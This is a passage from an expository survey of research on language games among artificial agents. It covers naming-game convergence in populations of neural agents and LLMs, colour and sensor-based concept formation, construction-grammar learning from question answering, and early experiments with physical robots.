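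The number of available symbols also affects conventionality. On CelebA, fixed-role speakers reached 80.5% conventionality with ten symbols but only 6.1% with 500. A likely reason is that a large vocabulary lets each speaker use its own symbols without confusing the listeners. Two-way agents used a core of 31 to 35 symbols, no matter how many more were available.

The discrimination score was even more important for success. A version that chose symbols by their similarity to the topic alone got only 38.1% of the CelebA games right and 9.7% of the MSCOCO games, which was no better than guessing.

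Newcomers also learn faster when a population's language is more uniform. In colour-naming populations of 100 agents, the team varied the strength of the imitation term and then added a new agent as a listener. The newcomer needed about 10,000 games to reach 95% success in populations trained without imitation, and under 5,000 where imitation was strongest and the language most uniform.

After an average of 100,000 games per agent, success was 99.0% with 10 agents, 97.4% with 100 and 95.9% with 1,000, the largest population size tested. Conventionality stayed between 91% and 92%. This is a good result, but it comes only from ManyNames, where the listener chooses between two objects and four symbols covered 95% of what the ten-agent populations said. It does not show that 1,000 agents could agree on the 30 or more symbols that the faces require. The number of games each agent needed may also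 have stayed manageable because the vocabulary was fixed. In the minimal naming game, a larger population invents more names and then has to get rid of them, whereas these agents never had more than 100 symbols.

Toquebiau and colleagues acknowledge this fixed vocabulary as a limitation, since the agents cannot make up a new symbol when they need one. The agents also cannot combine symbols, and a single symbol tends to stand for several features at once. On CelebA, symbol 93 was associated with grey-haired men, and symbol 71 with smiling, youth and blond hair, so an agent could not combine one symbol for "smiling" with another for "blond".

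### Language models that agree on a letter

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game. Each population consisted of 24 agents running the same model, and the names were ten letters. In every game, two agents each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained these rules and a record of its last five games. Agents were not told that they belonged to a population or that their partners kept changing, and the letters did not refer to any object.

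All four models tested reached a consensus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3 did so by about round 15, where a round is 24 games, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also converged, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters. In the 26-letter case, the agents settled on "A", which nearly all of them chose before they had any experience of the game. That result is weaker evidence of negotiation than it looks, because copies of one model can agree simply by sharing a preference.

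With other letters, the agents closely followed the rule of the minimal naming game. In a test with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match in its first game and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They thought convergence was trivial because the simulation code itself cut an agent's list of words down to the word that last matched. The models might also have been repeating what their training data contained about such games. When they showed the rules to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move.

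In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defended the cut as a standard part of the naming game. They also found that the models always assumed they were facing a single partner. If agents had followed their own advice and stuck to their first successful letter, they would have blocked consensus, because different pairs begin with different letters. This is a good answer to the idea that the models were reproducing a known result for whole populations. But work on the minimal naming game had already shown that keeping the successful word and dropping the others is enough for consensus, so it is not very surprising that language models following a similar rule reach consensus too.

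More surprisingly, agents that chose Q and M equally often at the start still agreed on M more often than on Q, because they did not treat the two letters alike once they had some games to remember. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this effect in larger populations with pairs of words such as "her" and "his". They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then simulated agents with those probabilities instead of running the model for every move. Above a certain population size, every population that reached consensus settled on the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

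*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that such an outcome no longer counts as a norm, because repeated runs never produce a different one. The same applies to conventions in the ordinary sense. In the four-agent example, "fepo" was a convention because "luma" could just as well have won. If the same word wins in every run, the result may reflect only the model's bias toward that word.

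Even then, who talks to whom can change the result. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same recorded probabilities to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Agents with only a few fixed partners took up to 12 times as long to agree as agents who could meet anyone, and for two of GPT-4o's word pairs they usually settled on the other word.

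Conventions among language models can also be easy to overturn. Flint Ashery and colleagues added stubborn agents that always used the losing letter. The share of the population needed to win over the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25% in an experiment with people. In the most uneven of Passaro and colleagues' networks, a median of 3% was enough if the stubborn agents were the best-connected ones.

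These populations had nothing to talk about, which is what matters most for the question of grounding. Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random six-character strings and still got consensus. An agent could succeed without linking its letter to anything except other agents' choices, so perfect agreement is no evidence that the letter refers to something. In the colour game that Nevens and colleagues describe, by contrast, two robots look at the same green toy. One links the word "fusemo" to its own colour reading of (7, 246, 9), and the other links it to a reading of (5, 243, 2). Their agreement is useful only because each can use the word to find the toy.

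Unlike the language models, Toquebiau and colleagues' fixed-role agents had hardly any common language. They could still use their symbols to pick out faces they had never seen, so the symbols were linked to the images. Convergence on a word therefore shows coordination, but showing that the word is grounded requires testing whether the agents can use it for new objects.

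## How agents build concepts from sensor readings

Two agents that use the same word have each worked out its meaning from their own sensor readings and past games. In the Talking Heads experiment, the agents were more likely to arrive at similar meanings because their discrimination trees halved the same scales at the same points. Later models lacked this shared structure, so researchers could measure how far the agents' concepts diverged and how much they could differ before communication failed.

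### Colour categories with and without language

There is no natural boundary between blue and green, yet speakers of a language largely agree on which colours are which. Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, compared three explanations for this agreement. Nativists think people are born with the categories. Empiricists think people with similar eyes and surroundings learn the same categories independently. Culturalists think people also have to talk to each other to align their categories. Steels and Belpaeme simulated each view, usually with ten agents, to find out which would work best for robots. They took no position on which is true of humans.

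The agents received measurements of the light reflected by 1,269 Munsell chips, the paint samples that anthropologists use to study colour words. Each colour became three numbers, which measured lightness, red versus green, and yellow versus blue. An agent stored a category as one or more points in this three-dimensional space. A point's response to a colour at distance d is exp(−d²/200), which is 1 at the point itself, 0.61 at a distance of 10 and almost zero at 50. The category's total response is a weighted sum over its points, and the agent put each colour in the category that responded most strongly. Because the points could be anywhere in the space, the agents no longer shared a set of possible boundaries.

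In the simulation without language, an agent looked at four chips at least 50 units apart and had to find a category that fitted only one of them. After a success, it strengthened that category. After a failure, it created a new category centred on that chip or, if it was succeeding 95% of the time, added a point to the best-matching category. All weights decayed slightly after each game, so unused categories faded. Within 1,000 games, the agents' success rate was close to 100%, but they had divided up the colours differently from one another.

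In the simulation with language, the agents also played the guessing game. Each successful game strengthened the category behind the word, so categories that partners understood were more likely to survive. Communicative success reached about 90%. Steels and Belpaeme explain that some colours fall between two categories, and the agents disagree about these much as people argue over the colour of a shirt.

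In the model of the nativist view, agents had fixed categories from birth. The more successful half of each generation survived, and each survivor left a copy of itself with a random mutation, such as an extra or missing category.

Steels and Belpaeme ran five populations of each kind and measured the average distance between two agents' sets of categories, which is zero if the sets are identical:

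| | Same population | Different populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without language | 9.2 to 9.8 | 10.1 to 11.3 |
| Learning with language | 0.3 to 0.6 | 3.8 to 6.1 |
| Genetic evolution | 0.05 to 0.4 | 3.7 to 6.3 |

The first column exaggerates the effect of language. Agents from populations that had never met were also about twice as close with language as without it, though they could not have agreed on anything. Steels and Belpaeme point out that the measure tends to fall when agents have more categories, which may account for some of the drop. The effect is still large when agents from the same population are compared with strangers, which is a safer test. Without language, strangers were on average only 1.1 times as far apart as members of the same population, compared with about 12 times with language.

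Evolution produced equally uniform categories, but more slowly. When Steels and Belpaeme added four new colours to an environment of seven, learners adapted within about two dozen games, while evolving agents took about 20 generations. Cultural learning also allowed newcomers without any words or categories to learn the existing ones in a population of five, as long as agents were not replaced too quickly.

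These simulations drew chips at random, which may have been unfair to the empiricists, who expect learners to pick up patterns in the colours around them. Steels and Belpaeme therefore repeated the learning without language, this time using pixels from photographs of natural and urban scenes. With a standard clustering method, the agents' categories still differed from one another, though about half as much as with random colours. Their correlation with human colour categories was hardly higher, at 0.62 for natural scenes and 0.58 for urban scenes, compared with 0.56 for random colours.

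### Objections to the colour study

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the study with commentaries from other researchers. The psychologist James Hampton objected that people do not see colours as isolated pixels. Lemons are yellow and blood is red, and an object's shape, size and smell help people tell which colours belong together. His objection seems right, and it makes the case against the empiricists the weakest part of the study. Steels and Belpaeme had allowed that richer experience might be enough for people to learn the human categories, but they considered it too risky to rely on for robots.

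Another difficulty is that each simulated population ended up with its own colour system, whereas colour terms in unrelated languages tend to cluster around similar colours. The philosopher Mohan Matthen suggested that human vision makes certain colours stand out, such as a red with no trace of yellow or blue. These colours could anchor the categories before anyone talks about them, and communication would then only adjust the boundaries. The study had already acknowledged that explaining such cross-cultural trends would require further constraints.

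Jules Davidoff and Claudio Luzzatti thought the simulations gave language too small a role. They described patients with normal colour vision who had lost their colour words after brain damage and could no longer sort colours. One patient kept matching each sample to the most similar one and, in some attempts, ended up with everything in a single group. The simulated agents could form categories without words because Steels and Belpaeme had given them a mechanism for it.

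Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, criticised the game itself, arguing that if two agents are looking at the same objects, one of them can simply point. He considered language more useful for teaching someone a category by description when no example is present, as in his zebra example. He also distinguished telling a colour from its neighbours, which is a relative judgement, from recognising what kind of thing something is when it appears alone. The first objection identifies a real limit of one-word games, but it does not affect the finding that such games can align categories. The second is only partly fair, since the agents' categories could classify a single colour, even though the game never required it.

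The guessing game also gives learners more help than children usually get. Paul Vogt and Andrew Smith noted that adults rarely correct children's use of words. In their simulations of language evolution, agents learned by tracking which objects were present when they heard a word, without finding out whether they had understood it. The agents eventually developed a shared vocabulary, but they took much longer than agents playing the guessing game, and their categories differed more.

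Kimberly Jameson, who studies colour naming, pointed out that every agent in the study perceived colours identically, whereas human communities include colour-blind people who still use the common words. Robots' cameras also differ, and Steels and Belpaeme had cited this as a reason to coordinate categories through language, but they did not simulate such differences.

### Concepts with a weight for each sensor

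Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions*, designed agents that can differ in their sensors and can form concepts from any set of numerical measurements. Each sensor channel gives a reading between 0 and 1. For each channel, a concept stores a weight ω (how much the channel matters), a mean μ (the typical reading) and a deviation σ (how far readings usually stray from the mean). The similarity between a concept and an object with readings x is

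similarity = Σ (ωᵢ / Σω) × exp(−|xᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ)

A channel contributes its full share of the total weight when its reading equals the mean. It contributes 37% of that share when the reading is one deviation from the mean, and 5% when it is three deviations away.

Like Toquebiau and colleagues' agents, the speaker measures how much better a word fits the topic than it fits the closest competing object. It considers only words with a positive gap, multiplies each gap by the word's score and says the word with the highest result. The listener points to the object most similar to its own concept for that word. An agent that invents or learns a new word uses its own readings of the topic as the means of that word's concept.

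Here is an example with invented numbers. The speaker has channels for size and redness and has built its concept of "tolu" from four earlier objects. The arrows show how the concept changes after a successful game.

| | Topic | Other object | Weight | Mean | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.62 | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.05 → 0.049 |
| Redness | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.10 → 0.15 |

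At first, the topic is one deviation from the mean in size and three in redness, so its similarity is 0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.21. The other object is eight deviations away in size and one in redness, so its similarity is 0.18. The topic's similarity is slightly higher, so the speaker says "tolu", and the listener points to the right object.

The speaker now updates its means and deviations with the topic's readings. It also looks for the combination of channels that would have best separated the two objects, which is size alone because redness favoured the wrong object. The speaker raises the weight for size and lowers the one for redness, moving both along the curve 1 / (1 + exp(−x/2)), which keeps them between 0 and 1. An increase is one step along this curve and a decrease is five, so agents quickly discard channels that don't help. After these updates, the similarities are 0.42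 for the topic and 0.08 for the other object, and "tolu" has become mainly a word about size after a single game.

The word's score rises by 0.1, as in Steels's guessing game, but each of the other words the speaker could have used loses at most 0.02, and those closest in meaning lose the most. The listener makes the same kinds of changes using its own readings. After a wrong guess, only the listener adjusts its concept.

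### Objects, wines and credit cards

Botoko Ekila and colleagues tested the model with populations of ten agents that played a million games, in scenes of 3 to 10 items. They used three sets of data:

- *Rendered objects*, from 85,000 computer-generated images of simple solids, with 20 measurements such as area, colour and position
- *Wines*, with 11 chemical measurements for each of 4,898 samples
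- *Credit-card transactions*, with 28 numbers for each of 284,807 records

The last two contain nothing that a robot could see or handle, which is relevant to whether grounding requires a body. The results below are averages over ten runs on items that the agents had not encountered in training. The team measured conventionality by checking in each game whether the listener would have chosen the speaker's word for the same topic.

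| | Success (%) | Conventionality (%) | Words in use per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered objects | 99.7 | 93.9 | 47 |
| Wines | 99.7 | 88.7 | 53 |
| Credit-card transactions | 99.7 | 87.7 | 51 |

Random guessing would succeed about 18% of the time if all scene sizes were equally common. In the training run with rendered objects, the agents' success rate reached about 90% after 50,000 games. Their vocabularies peaked at around 90 words and then shrank as competing words fell out of use.

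People can interpret an agent's concepts directly if they know what the sensor channels measure. In one agent, "zapose" had a positive weight only for residual sugar, with a mean of 12.3 grams per litre, so it is a word for medium-sweet wine. In an agent that worked with credit-card records, "bogezi" also had a positive weight for only one channel, but that channel was a statistical mixture of undisclosed transaction details, so a person can't tell what the word means.

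In another experiment, agents trained on images in which cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. The two sets of colours were then swapped for the test. Success stayed at 99.6% and conventionality at 93.5%. The words had not become tied to the training combinations, which is good evidence that agents can use them for new objects. However, the swap left size and position unchanged, so words based on them would work as well as before. Disrupting these too would have made the test harder.

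Another commentator on the colour study, the neural-network researcher Stephen Grossberg, had warned that a changing environment could quickly erase what such agents had learned. Botoko Ekila and colleagues tested their own model for this by training agents on the rendered objects, then on the wines, and then testing them on the objects again. Success was 99.6% both before and after the wine training, probably because agents adjust a concept only when they use its word, so talking about wine left their concepts for the objects unchanged.

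### When agents perceive differently

Further tests with the rendered objects answer Jameson's objection, at least for artificial agents. The team gave each agent its own random set of sensors, removed sensors halfway through training, or shifted the readings.

| | Success (%) | Conventionality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same 20 sensors for everyone | 99.7 | 93.9 |
| 19 random sensors per agent | 98.5 | 89.7 |
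| 10 random sensors per agent | 85.6 | 59.0 |
| Each agent loses 1 sensor halfway | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| Each agent loses 10 sensors halfway | 90.0 | 66.6 |
| Large fixed shift for each sensor | 99.6 | 93.7 |
| Small new shift in every game | 98.4 | 82.7 |
| Large new shift in every game | 87.0 | 46.6 |

Two agents with ten random sensors each share only five on average, yet they understood each other in more than four games out of five. Populations whose agents all had the same ten sensors reached 99.6% success, so the mismatch caused more trouble than the missing information. Agents probably tolerate some of the mismatch because different sensors can measure similar things. One agent's concept for "demoxu", which it used mostly for small spheres, relied on three different measurements of area. A partner with only one of these could still pick out nearly the same objects, so the two agents would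 mean nearly the same thing by the word even though their concepts contained different measurements.

Agents that lost ten sensors halfway through the experiment did better on every measure than agents that never had them. Botoko Ekila and colleagues report this advantage without limiting it to ten sensors, but agents that lost one sensor had slightly lower success than those that never had it (98.3% compared with 98.5%), a difference well within the variation between runs. Learning a common language before the damage seems to help when the damage is severe.

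The fixed shifts had almost no effect, even when their typical size was as large as the whole scale from 0 to 1. This follows from the similarity formula. If a sensor always reads 0.3 too high, the agent's mean for that channel is also 0.3 too high, so the difference between the reading and the mean is unchanged. The result is useful for robots with badly calibrated cameras, but it provides little evidence about sensors that distort some readings more than others.

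Shifts that change from game to game do not cancel out in this way. But they affect every object in a scene equally, so an agent can tell which object is larger or redder even when the absolute values are unreliable. This helps explain why success stayed at 87% with the largest shifts. Conventionality fell much further, to 47%. As in Toquebiau and colleagues' fixed-role populations, agents could communicate successfully even when they chose different words.

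### Words for things that do not look alike

In these experiments, the agents chose what their words would cover. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) instead had a teacher choose and tested how well agents learned the words, some of which covered things that look quite different. The agents saw photographs through DINOv2, a pretrained vision network that turns each image into a vector and stayed fixed throughout. The words, such as "slithy", "mimsy" and "vorpal", came from Lewis Carroll and served as arbitrary labels.

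The simplest learner averaged the vectors of the examples for each word and gave a new image the word with the closest average. With five examples each of frogs, horses and ships, it named 98% of 60 new images correctly. Vera then made words that each covered two categories, pairing the categories by how far apart the network placed them. The agents had five examples per word and three words to choose from, so guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

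| What each word covers | Correct names (%) |
|---|---|
| One category | 94 |
| Two similar categories | 85 |
| Two moderately different categories | 65 |
| Two very different categories | 53 |

The last group's 53% is well above the 33% expected by chance, although Vera describes it as approaching chance. The decline is still clear, and averaging unlike examples into one vector does not fully explain it, because a learner that kept every example separately did almost exactly as well at each level. That learner was better at the reverse task of finding an image for a given word.

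Categories that look alike are often related in meaning too, so Vera ran another experiment to separate the effects of appearance and meaning. It used pairs from 100 categories of photographs and measured their relatedness in meaning with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Accuracy was 88% for similar-looking pairs and 82% for different-looking pairs, whether or not the pairs were related in meaning. The gap was smaller than in the first experiment, perhaps because only one of the three words now covered a pair. Relatedness was unlikely to help much, because the learners had no information about meaning except what was in the images. The experiment measured visual similarity with DINOv2, which may not always match human judgement.

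In a further experiment, Vera had several agents learn the words from different examples and then exchange their answers. The agents converged on shared usage, but more because they had the same vision network than because of the exchange, which only refined the agreement. Steels and Belpaeme had found the opposite: their agents also perceived everything identically, but needed language to agree. The tasks were different, however. Vera's agents learned words that a teacher had already defined, from photographs in groups that the network could largely tell apart. The colour agents had to divide up a continuous space themselves, and many divisions were equally useful. Shared perception can be enough for a task like Vera's, but the colour agents also needed a way to settle on the same division.

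## From single words to grammar

An agent that says one word at a time needs a separate word for everything it might have to single out. In a world of simple solids that come in three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials, it would need 96 words to tell every kind of object apart. An agent that combines words needs only 15, one for each shape, colour, size and material, and it can describe a small green metal cylinder even if it has never come across one.

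A list of words does not show how the words fit together. A listener who hears only "dog", "cat" and "chase" can't tell which animal is chasing the other. *Agent-Based Models of Strategies for the Emergence and Evolution of Grammatical Agreement* (Beuls and Steels, 2013) gives the example "brown good book idea". The book is probably brown, since ideas have no colour, but either the book or the idea could be good. Languages resolve such ambiguities with grammar, mostly through word order in English and word endings in Latin. Grammar also shows what the listener should do with the words. "Block" on its own could be a request for a block or part of a question about how many blocks there are.

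### Constructions for speaking and listening

Steels and his collaborators write their agents' grammars in Fluid Construction Grammar (FCG), a software framework that dates from 2004. It is based on construction grammar, a school of linguistics that treats everything a speaker knows about a language as constructions, which are stored pairings of a form with a meaning. A construction can be as small as the word "cube" or as general as the pattern behind "the dog chases the cat", which links an event to its two participants. FCG is used mainly in simulations of communicating agents, according to *PyFCG* (Van Eecke and Beuls, 2025), but linguists also test their analyses with it.

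In the experiments on questions, the meaning of a question is a small program that an agent can run on the scene in front of it. Nevens, Doumen and colleagues (2022), in *Language Acquisition through Intention Reading and Pattern Finding*, give the program for "What color is the cube?":

1. Take all the objects in the scene.
2. Keep only the cubes.
3. Check that exactly one object is left.
4. Look up its colour.

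A listener finds constructions whose forms match the words it hears, joins their meanings into a program, and runs the program to get the answer. A speaker starts from a program, finds constructions whose meanings cover it, and says their forms. Both use the same stored constructions, so once an agent has worked out a pattern as a listener, it can also use the pattern to ask questions.

### Learning a question from its answer

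Children hear the words but never see the program. The psychologist Michael Tomasello divides their task into two parts. *Intention reading* means working out from the situation what a speaker meant, and *pattern finding* means generalising across utterances and their inferred meanings.

Intention reading can only produce guesses. *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?* (Beuls and Van Eecke, 2024) describes a Flemish toddler who heard adults say "goed weekend" ("have a good weekend") when leaving the day-care centre. At home, the toddler began saying it before leaving the room to fetch a toy. The child had understood that the phrase was a farewell, but not that it referred to the weekend.

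Nevens and colleagues turned both processes into procedures for an artificial learner. The learner and a tutor share a scene from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images of solids with English questions about them. Either agent can ask a question. The learner starts with no words or grammar. When it fails to answer the tutor's question, the tutor gives it the correct answer but not the program that produces that answer.

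Beuls and Van Eecke illustrate the learning with two questions. In one, the tutor asks "How many blocks are there?" and then gives the answer, 4.

1. The learner tries combinations of operations until it finds one that gives 4, such as taking the scene, keeping the cubes and counting them. It stores this program with the whole question, because it cannot yet tell which word goes with which part.
2. In another scene, the tutor asks "How many spheres are there?" and the answer is 3. The learner finds that keeping the balls and counting them gives 3.
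3. The two questions differ in one word and the two programs in one concept. The learner therefore stores the pattern "How many ?X are there?" with a program that keeps whatever fits ?X and counts it. It also stores "blocks" with the concept of a cube and "spheres" with the concept of a ball.
4. It records that both words can fill the slot ?X.

If the tutor now asks "How many cylinders are there?", the learner has the whole program except one concept, so it only needs to find a concept that gives the right number. Known words help in the same way. A learner that knows "red" and "block" but has never heard "What is the red block made of?" can search for the rest of the program and store a pattern with two slots. If it knows both the pattern and the word but has not heard them together, it only has to record that the word fits the slot.

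Usually, more than one program gives the right answer. If the first scene also contained four metal objects, the learner might store "How many blocks are there?" as a question about metal objects. The learner removes such mistakes by scoring constructions as agents do in the guessing game, except that a failure lowers the score by 0.4 instead of 0.1. A new construction starts at 0.5, and the learner deletes it if its score reaches 0, as happens when it fails in its first two games.

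Nevens and colleagues ran the experiment ten times, with 250,000 games per run. After 5,000 games, the agents succeeded 78% of the time. The learner could have heard at most half of the 10,044 possible questions by then, so it was not just memorising them. Its inventory had grown to 1,048 constructions, including 838 patterns with slots. Many of these patterns were barely more general than a single question, or came from a wrong guess about the meaning.

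The inventory then shrank to 492 constructions after 25,000 games and to 149 by the end. The final set consisted of 85 patterns, 33 single words and 31 whole questions. The scoring favours general patterns only indirectly. A more general pattern applies to more questions, so it has more chances to succeed, and each success lowers the scores of its narrower competitors.

Success stayed above 99.9% after about 25,000 games, which Beuls and Van Eecke report as full success, but took 200,000 games to reach a stable 100%. As with "Xagadude" in the guessing game, a wrong meaning can go unnoticed until it leads to a different answer in a new scene.

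### What the learner had from the start

The learner started with no grammar, but it had a concept for every colour, shape, size and material, with red and blue, for example, both classed as colours. It also had six operations: the four in the cube example, plus counting objects and checking whether there are any. Nevens and colleagues based these on CLEVR's own annotations, so the learner already had the operations that the questions required. It received a list of objects with descriptions such as "large, yellow, metal, cube" instead of an image, so it made no perceptual errors. The team also left out questions about comparisons, spatial relations and logical combinations such as "either spheres or cylinders".

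The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn grammar from answers alone when its concepts and operations suit the task. It provides little evidence about grounding, because it did not cover the link between "red" and anything a camera might register.

Botoko Ekila, Verheyen and colleagues (2025) added that link in *Constructions All the Way Up*. Their learner first played 5,000 one-word games with a tutor and built its concepts from sensor readings, as in the earlier concept experiments. The tutor then asked questions about how many objects there were, whether something existed, and what attributes an object had, with 5,000 games for each type. To select "the red ones", the learner now had to calculate how well each object matched its own concept of red.

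The learner also grouped concepts into sizes, colours, materials and shapes by comparing which slots their words could fill. In questions such as "Are there any small red metal objects?", size words fill the first slot, colour words the second and material words the third. This is distributional learning, as in the example of mangoes and bananas, except that the learner compared slots instead of neighbouring words. It complemented grounding, since the learner got its concept of red through its sensors and used the slots to work out that red is in the same category as blue.

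On 1,000 scenes held back from training, the learner answered 99.65% of questions correctly. Most errors came from unusual sensor readings. The inventory did not grow and then shrink this time, because the learner began the questions with correct word meanings and made fewer wrong guesses. It ended with about 184 constructions. The operations were still built in, and the task was also easier in some respects, because the team removed synonyms such as "ball" for "sphere", which left 1,935 questions, and introduced the question types one at a time.

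### Grammar without a tutor

In both experiments, the tutor already knew English. Beuls and Steels studied how a population could develop its own grammatical markers. They gave ten agents a shared vocabulary but no grammar. The speaker chose up to three objects in a scene, found words that distinguished each one, and said all the words in random order. The hearer had to point to the same objects without knowing how many there were or which words belonged together.

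Suppose the hearer receives words for "red", "small" and "round". They may all describe one object, or each may describe a different one. There are also three ways to divide them between two objects, which makes five possibilities. With 10 words there are 115,975, and with 20 words about 52 trillion. The hearer can rule out groupings that match nothing in the scene, or that combine properties no object could have. But even with both kinds of knowledge, many utterances in the simulations remained ambiguous.

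The agents solved this with a form of grammatical agreement. In the Latin *illarum duarum bonarum feminarum* ("of those two good women"), the repeated ending shows that all four words belong together. In the simulation, the speaker first interprets its own utterance as a hearer would. If the utterance is ambiguous or takes too much effort to interpret, the speaker invents a marker such as "-riizu" and attaches it to every word about the same object. A hearer who notices an unknown string repeated in an utterance treats it as a marker and groups the words that carry it. Hearers score markers much as they score competing words, so the population gradually comes to prefer the same ones.

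After about 300 games, or 60 per agent, the population had settled on three markers, the fewest that work when a speaker may talk about three objects. The markers also survived when Beuls and Steels gradually replaced half the agents over 1,000 games.

Markers in human languages usually carry some meaning too, such as plural or feminine. In another version, the agents' markers therefore stood for features like medium or large size. The agents had to agree on meanings as well as forms, which took longer and left them with about 15 markers. They agreed faster when speakers turned existing words into markers, because hearers could guess the meaning more easily. Human languages have also turned words into markers. In Dyirbal, an Australian language, the marker *m-* comes from *mayi*, a word for food other than meat.

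Beuls and Steels also simulated how markers wear down. Speakers occasionally dropped a marker's last sound, and agents adopted the shorter form once they had heard it twice. The average marker shrank from seven sounds to four, and agents communicated no less successfully.

The idea of marking came from Beuls and Steels, however, who programmed the agents to check for ambiguity, to mark all words about the same object, and to recognise a repeated string as a marker. The agents only had to settle on which markers to use and what each one meant. This is still a real result, since nobody chose the markers for them, but it explains how a population agrees on a grammar better than it explains where grammar comes from.

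Agreement also doesn't fully solve the problem of the dog and the cat, because it shows which words describe the same animal but not which animal is doing the chasing. *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* recounts how other researchers have studied case marking and word order in similar simulations. VUB AI Lab's *Emergence of syntax* describes agents that negotiate shared word patterns and then introduce syntactic categories so that they need fewer patterns. Hierarchical structure appears when the agents start to express relations between objects.

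### Why longer sentences are harder to learn

A learner that has only a question and its answer must search for the right program, and the number of candidates grows quickly with the length of the question. With 15 concepts, there are 15 programs that select objects by one concept and count them. "How many small red metal cubes are there?" needs four selections, so trying every sequence would mean checking 15⁴, or 50,625, programs. Many of these are equivalent, because the order of the selections doesn't matter. But the answer to such a specific question is often 0 or 1, which many wrong programs would also give, and a yes-or-no answer is not much more informative.

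The main remedy is to build on what the learner already understands. *Learning from partial meanings*, from the VUB AI Lab, explains that the learner can immediately discard any program that lacks the parts it knows. If it knows the pattern and every word except "cubes", only 15 of the 50,625 programs remain. This works best when the learner hears simple questions before difficult ones, which Botoko Ekila and colleagues ensured by teaching in stages.

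Even so, their 2025 experiment left out the same comparisons, spatial relations and logical combinations as the one in 2022. They report that a grammar De Vos and colleagues wrote by hand, with concepts grounded in a similar way, reached 96% on the full set of CLEVR questions. Constructions can therefore represent the longer questions, but learning those constructions from answers alone remains unsolved.

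Another approach avoids the search by giving the learner the meanings. *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora* (2026) uses sentences already labelled with the event and its participants. In a small demonstration, an agent learned the verbs "give" and "send" and the sentence patterns in "she sent him a letter" and "she sent a letter to him", then applied them to a new sentence. This kind of grammar captures who did what to whom, and it can cover much more of English than a grammar for questions about coloured solids. But the labels are symbols that someone attached to a text, so the agent cannot recognise an actual letter or see who receives it.

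According to *The Computational Learning of Construction Grammars* (2024), a review of the field, annotated text is necessary for now but cannot be the end point. Ideally, agents would work out what people mean in real situations, using basic abilities that psychologists have found in humans. The review calls this goal "probably too ambitious for the short term".

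## Language games on physical robots

In the naming game, an agent always finds out which object its partner means, and in the first experiment on questions, the learner was given each scene as a list of objects. A robot has to build such a list from its sensor data and then work out which object its partner means. Steels considered it extraordinarily difficult to get a speaker and a listener to attend to the same thing. The two also see the scene from different positions, so they measure different features and may even divide the scene into different objects. If they use speech, the speech recogniser can get words wrong.

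### Getting two robots to attend to the same thing

Steels and Vogt worked with Lego vehicles about 30 centimetres long. These had no cameras, only sensors for infrared, visible light, touch and battery level. They shared an arena with a lamp-lit charging station and several boxes with lights inside. Before two robots could exchange a word, they had to go through four steps:

1. *Meeting.* Each robot emitted infrared to avoid obstacles, which also allowed others to detect it. A would-be speaker sent a radio request, and the other robot stopped. The speaker drove towards the strongest infrared signal, and the hearer then turned to face it.
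2. *Looking around.* Each robot turned in a full circle while recording its sensors. It could not measure how far it had turned, so it stopped when the readings matched those from the start.
3. *Finding objects.* The light sensors came in pairs, one on the left and one on the right. When the readings of a pair crossed, the robot was facing something, and it recorded an object there.
4. *Pointing.* The speaker had no arm, so it turned towards the topic. It emitted infrared from all four sides, and the hearer counted the beams sweeping past to work out which quarter of the arena the speaker was now facing. A speaker that stayed still meant itself.

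The hearer therefore had information about which object was the topic before it received the word by radio. The game succeeded if a meaning the hearer had stored for the word distinguished that object from the others.

These preparations worked about 75% of the time. Sometimes a robot turned too far and lost its bearings, or the hearer miscounted the beams. After 45 games, the two robots agreed on what was around them 88.5% of the time, but they recognised each other as the topic only 31% of the time, and other objects less often. Steels and Vogt report that one robot's name for itself was also its partner's word for it, but the lexicons they printed show that the partner had also tried that word for itself ten times and succeeded once. The experiment shows that robots can carry out every step of a language game, but 45 games were too few to produce a settled vocabulary.

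Vogt had to drop much of this procedure before the robots could play thousands of games, as described in *How mobile robots can self-organise a vocabulary* (2015), the book version of a 2000 thesis. The robots took about a minute and a half per game to find and face each other, or 25 hours for every 1,000 games, so Vogt positioned them by hand. Steels and Vogt had reported three games a minute, which can't have included such a long approach each time. Physical pointing had not worked well either, so Vogt simulated it in software. The robots still sensed their surroundings, but an ordinary computer did the categorising and naming afterwards.

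One reason for moving this work off the robots was timing. In a related game, one robot followed another and named its movements. The control program normally updated the motors 40 times a second, but categorising took longer than one update, so the follower lost track of the other robot.

The robots had only four lights left to talk about, but even these were difficult because real sensors gave different readings for the same light depending on the robot's position, the surrounding light, the battery level and wear. Each robot therefore formed many categories for each light. It could link one word to several of these categories, and successful games strengthened the links they used. In Vogt's best experiments, the robots came close to using only a few words for each light.

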